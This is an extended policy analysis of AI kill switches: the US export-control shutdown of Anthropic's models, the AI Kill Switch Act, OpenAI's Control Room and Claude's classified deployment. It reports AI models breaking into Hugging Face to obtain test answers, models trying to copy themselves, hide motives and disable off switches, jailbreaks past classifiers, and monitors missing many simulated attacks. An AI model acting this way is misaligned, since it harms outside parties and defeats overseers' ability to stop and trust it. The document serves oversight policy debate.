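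The government's case is stronger if the worry is what a better jailbreak might allow. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, and only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities, so a gap in them deserves attention even if it lets through only trivial material. Anthropic replies that it deliberately sets the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a small gap exposes only harmless work. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one before launch.

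### The terms of the return

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms, and it promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for further Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

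Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended existing joint work. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to them.

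The technical repair was therefore an update to a filter, which a developer can make on a hosted model without cutting off users. Whether that could have happened on 12 June is disputed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model. Anthropic thought the finding too minor to justify a recall, and said that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.

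In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements and to change the list of approved organisations at any time. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### When using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter. Under US export rules, the Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls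 Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national everywhere.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows a licence requirement where goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of named countries, including China and Russia. The department had never used that regulation to justify a worldwide requirement.

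Lawyers' main doubt was whether providing access to a hosted model counts as an export. Export law covers intangible things. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. But the engineer has to release the technology itself, and a Fable 5 user receives only answers, not the model's weights. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

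Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, nevertheless found the government's authority plausible. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the model's weights fit export law best, but that a control on them would bar only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to repair the fault. The model's answers could also count as technology if they contain information necessary for developing or using something the law already controls, such as tools for cyberattacks. A ban on all use by foreigners is harder to defend on that basis, because most answers contain no such information. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

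The government could also argue that using a model can amount to obtaining it. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a method known as distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. If laborious reconstruction doesn't turn a program into controlled technology, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model.

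Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June for the evidence and for the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation procedure that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion LegalTech sued in federal court on 23 June to have the order struck down. It dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers note (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so no court decided whether the order was lawful, and the government can use the same argument again.

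### Customers and governments abroad

European politicians reacted within hours. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Nolan (2026) collects these reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* and notes that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside its borders. The European Commission said such export controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

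The immediate loss was probably smaller than these statements suggest. Few hospitals can have come to rely on Fable 5 in the three days it was available, and Opus 4.8 kept working. A similar order against a model in service for a year would do far more harm. Anthropic's customers also had no notice, whereas GPT-4o's users had two weeks' notice of its final removal from ChatGPT.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks the evidence is against some Europeans' belief that Washington aimed the order at them, because officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone. On this reading, the government singled out foreigners because the strongest tool it could use at once was export law, which distinguishes them from Americans. Christakis still finds the distinction a poor guide to danger, because the order barred a French engineer protecting a power grid but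 not an American criminal.

There is much less evidence of customers changing suppliers than of alarm. Nolan wrote about European businesses while Fable 5 was still offline, as did Birchall (2026) in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*. Neither reports a company that moved to a second supplier or a locally run model because of the shutdown. Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously and that no ready alternative existed. Arno Schäfer, who runs the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, said the conversation had changed, but UpCloud would benefit from such a change.

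In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46% of British organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43% said that cost and performance outweighed such concerns. On 3 June, before Anthropic had released the models, the European Commission published a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, so the plan was not a response to the switch-off. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some researchers in Europe wanted massive joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

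A second American supplier would have been enough of a backup in June, because the order covered only Anthropic. It might not be enough next time, since on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. A customer abroad is better protected by running a model's weights itself, if it can accept a weaker model and do its own maintenance.

### Whether the switch belongs to the government

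Rozenshtein described the practical effect of the order as a "global kill switch", which implies that if a developer can turn off a model, so can its government. Much of what happened supports this. Officials had no access to Anthropic's servers and didn't need it. They sent Anthropic a letter, and the company removed the models from users in every country within five hours, even though it publicly disagreed with the letter. No judge reviewed the order first, and the government did not publish it.

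The government told Anthropic to switch the models off on Friday morning and again at 1 p.m., and Anthropic refused both times. The government then turned to a law that covers foreigners. Christakis finds no comparably clear and immediate power to withdraw a model from American users. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is much better suited to making companies produce things than to making them recall a product. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the government's letter and kept serving Americans. Because it couldn't, it shut the models off for everyone, which was a wider shutdown than the law clearly allowed the government to order.

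The government may also have less need for legal orders. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request, but called this a short-term step. One person familiar with the Anthropic affair told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", and an administration official said any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight has good reason to agree to a request it might once have refused.

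This power belongs to the government with authority over the developer. Britain and France could neither stop the shutdown nor order one with the same reach. The power is also limited to systems that remain connected to the developer. An order to Google could in principle stop Gemini on a customer's own connected server, but not on an air-gapped network. It also could not stop copies of Gemma, which is openly published.

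Anthropic objected more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. It wants officials to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute that sets out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

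## A legal duty to keep an off switch: the AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working means of stopping their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Lieu's office gave two recent events as reasons for the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In June the government had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

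### The break-in at Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it involved two of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Lieu's office blamed GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI says the model driving the intrusion was an internal one it had never put on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

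OpenAI did not seem to know at the time that its agents were working together on the attack. It later said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely monitoring agents' logs was elementary. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. If so, OpenAI's main failure in July was that it did not notice the attack, and a legal duty to have an off switch would not have fixed that.

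The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Its provisions were therefore probably written more in response to the June shutdown than to the break-in, though they fit neither event well.

### Which companies, and what they must be able to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. The bill places duties on companies that operate such a system and offer it to others through a programming interface, hosted service or similar means, if they and their affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

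The duty can also apply to a company that didn't build the system. If Amazon earned $500 million in a year from selling access to Claude through Bedrock, Amazon and Anthropic would each need a way to stop Claude there.

The revenue test is ambiguous because the company must have earned the money from "such technology", which could mean one particular system or all the company's systems of that size. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. On the narrow reading, the bill could not have applied to it before 2027, however dangerous it was. On the broad reading, Anthropic's revenue from earlier models would have brought Fable 5 under the bill on its first day. Homeland Security could settle the question, because the bill requires it, acting through the director of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment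 and every year after that.

The department would also have 90 days to write a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, the running of the model to produce output;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The power to suspend selected users is the most practical of these for everyday misuse. Unlike June's ban on foreign users, it relies on information a host already has about accounts and their activity. The bill does not define shutting down or explain how it differs from stopping inference. The department must publish voluntary standards for a shutdown, but these aren't due until 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule.

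When it writes the rule, the department must consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a name that recalls the 2023 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues. Its possible measures include slowing the model's output, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the model, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu's office describes the ability to throttle a model as a requirement of the Act, but the text only requires the department to consider it. The department could write a rule that includes no intermediate measures between suspending selected users and stopping the model for everyone.

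### When the government could order a shutdown

The department could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

| Kind of incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No |
| Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend | Yes: at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
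| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| Loss of control: the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No |

Examples of a loss of control include a system that alters its own safety restrictions without permission, disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The general definition is much wider and does not require any risk, although *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarised it as an unintended "risky action". A determined lawyer could argue that GPT-4o met the definition in April 2025, when it sought users' approval in a way that OpenAI had not intended.

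The department can issue emergency orders only after an incident has occurred, which limits it less when a model disobeys than when someone misuses one. A model that hides its actions from a monitor has already caused a covered incident, even if it has done no damage, so the government could act early. But if someone finds a way to make a model help hackers, the department would normally have to wait for deaths or $100 million in damage. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". Evidence of a credible risk allows the department to require companies to have the graduated measures ready, but it isn't enough for an emergency order.

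The Act would probably not have authorised the shutdown that its sponsors cite as a reason for passing it, because nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model escaping control when the government acted in June. A future administration in the same position might well use export law again, which the bill leaves in place.

After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and telemetry, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic work, and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

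A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when the department must lift it, so customers could lose a model for weeks while the company argued its case.

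Ordinary violations, such as failing to maintain the required abilities, would carry civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions would carry up to $20 million a day. At the higher maximum, a company that earned just enough to be covered would lose a year's revenue from its models in 25 days. The department would have to give notice and offer a hearing before fining anyone, and take account of good-faith efforts to comply. Small violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery would not count.

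Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and the bill does not require an earlier warning. The deadline gives them time to investigate, but it is slow for an emergency power, because the company may be the only one that knows about the incident until it files the report.

### Hosted models, open weights and failed tests

The bill works best for a hosted model. As Anthropic's June shutdown showed, a large developer can already do much of what the bill would require. For such a company, the bill would mainly add legal duties to keep this ability in working order, report incidents and obey orders. When a cloud partner runs the model, as Amazon does on Bedrock, the department might need to send orders to both companies, which it could do if both met the revenue test.

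A model is much harder to shut down once its weights are openly published. A developer that only offers its weights for download would probably fall outside the bill, because a download is neither a programming interface nor a hosted service, though the department might argue that it is a "similar mechanism". Companies such as Google and OpenAI host some models, which could bring them under the bill, and have published the weights of others. If the department required them to be able to stop every downloaded copy of a large model, they could comply only by not publishing the weights of such models.

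When the department updates the bill's definitions, it must consider how a model's weights are made available, but the bill leaves the conclusion to the department. Lieu seems to have had hosted models in mind. In August he told the broadcaster CNBC that advanced "closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Exempting open weights would keep the duty achievable, but a user who lost access to a hosted model could then download an open one. A business that hosts someone else's open model could still be covered if it earned enough from that model.

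A third difficulty is that the definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July break-in, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, happened during a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this gap and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, but OpenAI had not released the model it was testing.

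The government might be able to get around both obstacles. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the models got out. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also mentions "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. As for unreleased models, the bill covers only companies that offer their technology to others, but on the broad reading of "such technology", a company that qualifies through its public models would have duties for its internal ones too. A court might accept these arguments, but it would be risky to leave the question unsettled until an emergency.

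Excluding tests makes sense when they affect nothing outside the test. Developers deliberately provoke models into deception and sabotage to find faults, and they would have a reason to test less if they had to report every success to the government. The exclusion could end when a model affects people or computers outside the test. This would still protect honest testing, and the reporting duty would clearly have applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

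### Accounts, servers, networks and data centres

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that an off switch can exist at several "intervention levels", from the physical hardware up to the software and communications that let an AI system act. Each level has at least one owner with technical control, who may not have developed the model or own it. Action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

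The following table applies this idea to the bill. The owners and side effects are typical ones, and will vary between services.

| What to cut off | Who usually controls it | Who else may lose service | Could the bill's emergency order reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account or access key | Developer or cloud partner | Colleagues and programs that share it | Yes, if the company is covered |
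| A model, for everyone | Developer or cloud partner | All the model's users | Yes, if the company is covered |
| One server or chip | Data centre operator | Other work on the same machine | Only if the operator is itself covered |
| A network address | Network operator | Other services at that address | Only if the operator is itself covered |
| A whole data centre | Data centre operator or power supplier | Every business that uses the building | Only if the owner is itself covered |

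Feldgoise and colleagues suggest responding to someone misusing a commercial model by blocking the person's network address, restricting access to the programming interface or disconnecting chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its host noticing may require several broader measures, and more coordination between those who control them. Officials first have to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that the measure worked.

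The bill's definition of loss of control includes a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, one step before copying itself to someone else's computer. But the emergency order can go only to a covered company. If a copy is already running elsewhere, stopping the original won't stop the copy, and the department would need other legal powers to reach the new host. Semafor reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch.

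In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local switch is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. He thought stopping AI globally would be almost impossible, but that local measures might be enough for the incidents seen so far. That seems right for what happened in July. The larger problem would be a system that had spread across many owners' machines before anyone noticed.

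Some proposals would therefore put the switch in the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggested to Hall that data centre chips could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop if none arrived. Either system would work as a lease that expires unless renewed, so it could stop a copy even if nobody knew where it was. But it would affect only chips with the mechanism built in, and the think tank says existing versions would need to be made harder to bypass. Whoever issued the licences or messages would also have far more power than the bill gives Homeland Security.

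Companies already sell narrower tools. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, session or agent, or everything running under a company's account. Axios reports that it blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work, so a business can stop its own agent without help from the model's developer.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has built an off switch for models running on its research infrastructure, the part of its business that the bill covers least clearly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks these models. The system connects to every research task in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

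According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”*, 2026), monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of models in training. Depending on the risk, they alert someone or pause the task. To stop a task, the monitoring system sends the task's ID number to Control Room. The next time the task requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the task's permission and refuses. Stopping a task can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because permissions are stored temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

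If someone turns off or tampers with Control Room, or if it breaks down, the servers refuse all requests from the tasks it controls until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. A model therefore cannot free itself by disabling the switch, but an ordinary software fault could halt research. OpenAI can tolerate that interruption in its own laboratories more easily than a hospital could if it relied on the model. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. Phoenix reports that OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system, with separate means of taking models offline.

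The 35 seconds start only once a person or monitoring system decides to intervene. Under the procedure OpenAI described after the break-in, an automated alert pages researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI wants to eventually automate shutdowns for severe problems. It described this plan in a letter to two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, on 2 September, but did not provide the logs of the July incident that Congress had requested. Casar called the refusal deeply concerning, according to The Next Web.

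Anthropic's testing shows why detection is likely to be weaker than the switch itself. The company ran 40 simulated attacks through its monitor ten times each. According to Axios, the monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught half of the 40. A switch that works in 35 seconds would not have helped against the attacks the monitor missed. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness because it requires companies to be able to stop a model but not to monitor it for signs that they should.

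### Who decides, and who else gets cut off

Critics of the bill worry most about who will control the switch. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object to kill switch proposals more generally. They think it is dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

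The bill's safeguards partly address the critics' concerns. Officials would have to identify a covered incident, consult two other parts of the government, choose a proportionate measure and explain it to Congress, and a court could review the order. This process would be more orderly than June's private letter and would make it hard to act on a whim, but the Secretary would still have wide discretion. The definition of loss of control is vague, the first appeal goes back to the Secretary who gave the order, and the company must obey until it wins. A stricter definition would address the concerns better than more consultation.

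Supporters reply that leaving the decision to companies is also risky. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use an off switch because they would lose money and customers. OpenAI's slow withdrawal of GPT-4o supports this. A government order would remove some of the competitive pressure on the company that receives it. But as DW points out, the government would still depend on the company's cooperation, because the bill leaves the shutdown to the company. The audits and fines are meant to secure that cooperation, but they can only follow once the company has failed to act.

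Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down powerful models. This is good evidence that the requirement is popular, but weaker evidence that the emergency power is, since a voter can want Anthropic to have an off switch without wanting Homeland Security to control it.

A shutdown can also harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt businesses around the world and advises them to plan for it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about continuity of service. An order covering a whole family of models would do more harm than the June shutdown because customers could not fall back on an older version. Few businesses can replace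 a supplier within hours.

The bill partly considers these customers. When the department writes the rule on required abilities, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of switching to a backup. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the damage a shutdown would do, or to choose the least disruptive measure that would work, as Feldgoise and colleagues recommend. Adding that requirement would help hospitals and power companies without weakening the government's ability to stop a dangerous model.

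Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group that supports the bill, argues that the bill would help the industry grow. He compares an off switch to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. This is plausible if the customer or developer controls the switch. But after the events of June, a foreign customer may see a switch controlled by the American government as a reason to buy elsewhere.

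### Other proposals and the bill's prospects

Other members of Congress have proposed related bills. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents. It could help companies build better switches without giving officials the power to use them. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. Feldgoise and colleagues list his bill and a Senate bill, S. 5417, among the proposals to require kill switches, and note that only some of these proposals would also let the government order that the switches be used.

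California is considering its own requirement. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order does not yet require any company to build one. Newsom appointed four advisers to help with the recommendations, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, an AI alignment researcher. They will consider an emergency shutoff for frontier models and independent inspectors based inside AI companies, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

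Congress could limit what California does next. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could block California's inspectors, though a duty only to keep an off switch doesn't clearly fall under any of those categories. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep more protective laws, but the revised text has not appeared. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu accepts that federal law may override weaker state rules, but says he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

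The European Union already has a comparable legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. It is unclear whether that duty applies to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI says it had never put the model on the market. According to The Next Web, the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about its use of these powers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has exercised them.

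The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the argument that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States. Britain has no power over most of the companies that build these models. It could still require them to be able to withdraw a model from British users, as the EU can for its own market, but this would not protect Britain from a rogue system attacking from servers abroad.

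Some support for a legal duty comes from the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September, Hall reports. But the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 30 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If that fails, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That may be easier in January, when Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus and joins the leadership that sets the chamber's agenda.

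## A model its developer says it cannot reach: Claude on classified networks

Four months before the AI Kill Switch Act reached the House, Anthropic told the courts that it had no way to stop the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon had declared the company a risk to national security, partly because it believed Anthropic could stop them.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It thought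 Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in mass surveillance. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, so two courts have ruled on it.

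### What the Pentagon feared

The department's reasons came largely from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's red lines. He also feared "hidden biases or backdoors" and "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that nothing in the government's file explained how Anthropic could technically do any of this.

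The government's claim then narrowed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. On 12 May the government wrote to the federal appeals court in Washington to update statements in its brief and a declaration, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MLex reported in *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says* that Anthropic argued the department had "abandoned" part of its case.

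In the San Francisco case, government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to the model "is not DoW's true concern". They now described a threat of "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would deliver a new version with something harmful hidden in it. This fear is more plausible than the original one, but it calls for different protection, because blocking remote commands with a closed network doesn't show what a developer trained into a model before delivering it.

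### What Anthropic swore

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector described the arrangement in sworn declarations. Anthropic gives a model to the department or one of its main contractors. The department and the cloud providers then test it, and nobody can use it in operations until they approve it. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback during the tests but does not run or supervise them. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut it down, or read what users type.

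Claude Gov, the military's version of Claude, comes with a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block an answer or influence the model.

The executives also swore that a deployed model is static, which addresses Michael's fear of drift. Using a model does not change its weights, so new data on the department's network does not retrain it. Anthropic cannot send a small patch either, but has to train a new model, which the department must test and approve before it replaces the old one. A model's behaviour can still change while its weights stay fixed, as Anthropic's server faults in 2025 showed. But the department and its contractors control the servers on a classified network, so they would be the ones to cause such a fault, and they would have to find it.

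There is good reason to believe Anthropic's account, although the company had an obvious interest in giving it. The government had possession of the systems, had ordered an audit of them for malicious software, and had months to produce contrary evidence, but produced none. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco treated the account as undisputed. The account covers only existing arrangements for national security systems. A federal office that used the ordinary commercial Claude through a cloud service had a different connection to Anthropic, with different safeguards.

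Anthropic cannot reach the model for two reasons. The network has no internet connection, and the department and its contractors control the accounts and machines, so Anthropic's staff cannot log in. The air gap alone would not stop a cleared engineer at a terminal inside the network, and some Anthropic employees hold Top Secret clearances. A customer that bought an air-gapped system but let the vendor's engineers administer it would have much less protection.

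### Three powers a vendor might have

The government's filings ran together three powers that a vendor might have over an installed model. It might stop a running copy, change one silently, or shape or withhold the next version. An air gap affects each of them differently:

| Power | What the vendor would need | Does an air gap remove it? | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a running copy | A remote command, a lease that expires, or a person inside | It blocks the remote command, but not the other two | Accept no leases and control who can log in |
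| Change a running copy silently | A way to replace the weights or the software around them | Yes, unless somebody carries the change in | Check signatures and control who installs files |
| Shape or withhold the next version | Control of training and delivery | No | Test each version, keep the old one, and have a second supplier |

An air gap can make a lease more dangerous to the customer, because a model with a lease like Google's 30-minute limit would shut down on a closed network without anyone sending a command. The customer needs to know that the software running the model contains no such timer. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company has "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence" Claude once it is in a classified environment. That would rule out a timer that Anthropic could let expire.

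The vendor might also reach a running copy through its partners, as Anthropic did through Amazon when it withdrew Fable 5. Someone at a cloud provider or defence contractor could presumably stop a model on a classified system too, if they had administrator rights. But they would be acting against their own military customer, and the department could see who had done it.

The Pentagon's arrangement limits Anthropic's power to change the model silently more effectively than it limits the company's other powers. The department has to approve new weights before they go onto the network. Anthropic could still describe a new version incompletely, and the department might not notice the omission. But Anthropic could not alter a version after the department had tested it.

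Anthropic does have the third power. In its brief, it concedes that it can influence how its models operate for the department "only prior to operational deployment". It used that influence to make Claude Gov more useful, for example by training it to handle classified material that the commercial model may refuse to work with. Anthropic could also train a model to refuse military tasks, and the model would do so without any connection to Anthropic, because the behaviour would already be in its weights.

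Withholding the next version is a weaker threat than it seems, because the department can keep running the one it has. That version becomes a greater disadvantage as rivals improve and adversaries adopt newer models. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months while the military changed suppliers, which suggests that the department took its dependence on the company seriously. Anthropic had already offered to help with the change.

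### What testing can find

The department tests a new Claude model by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks. The department then compares the answers with baselines for the model and with what people would answer. These tests should catch a model that often refuses military work. If testers give the same prompts to the previous version, they can also see how the new one differs.

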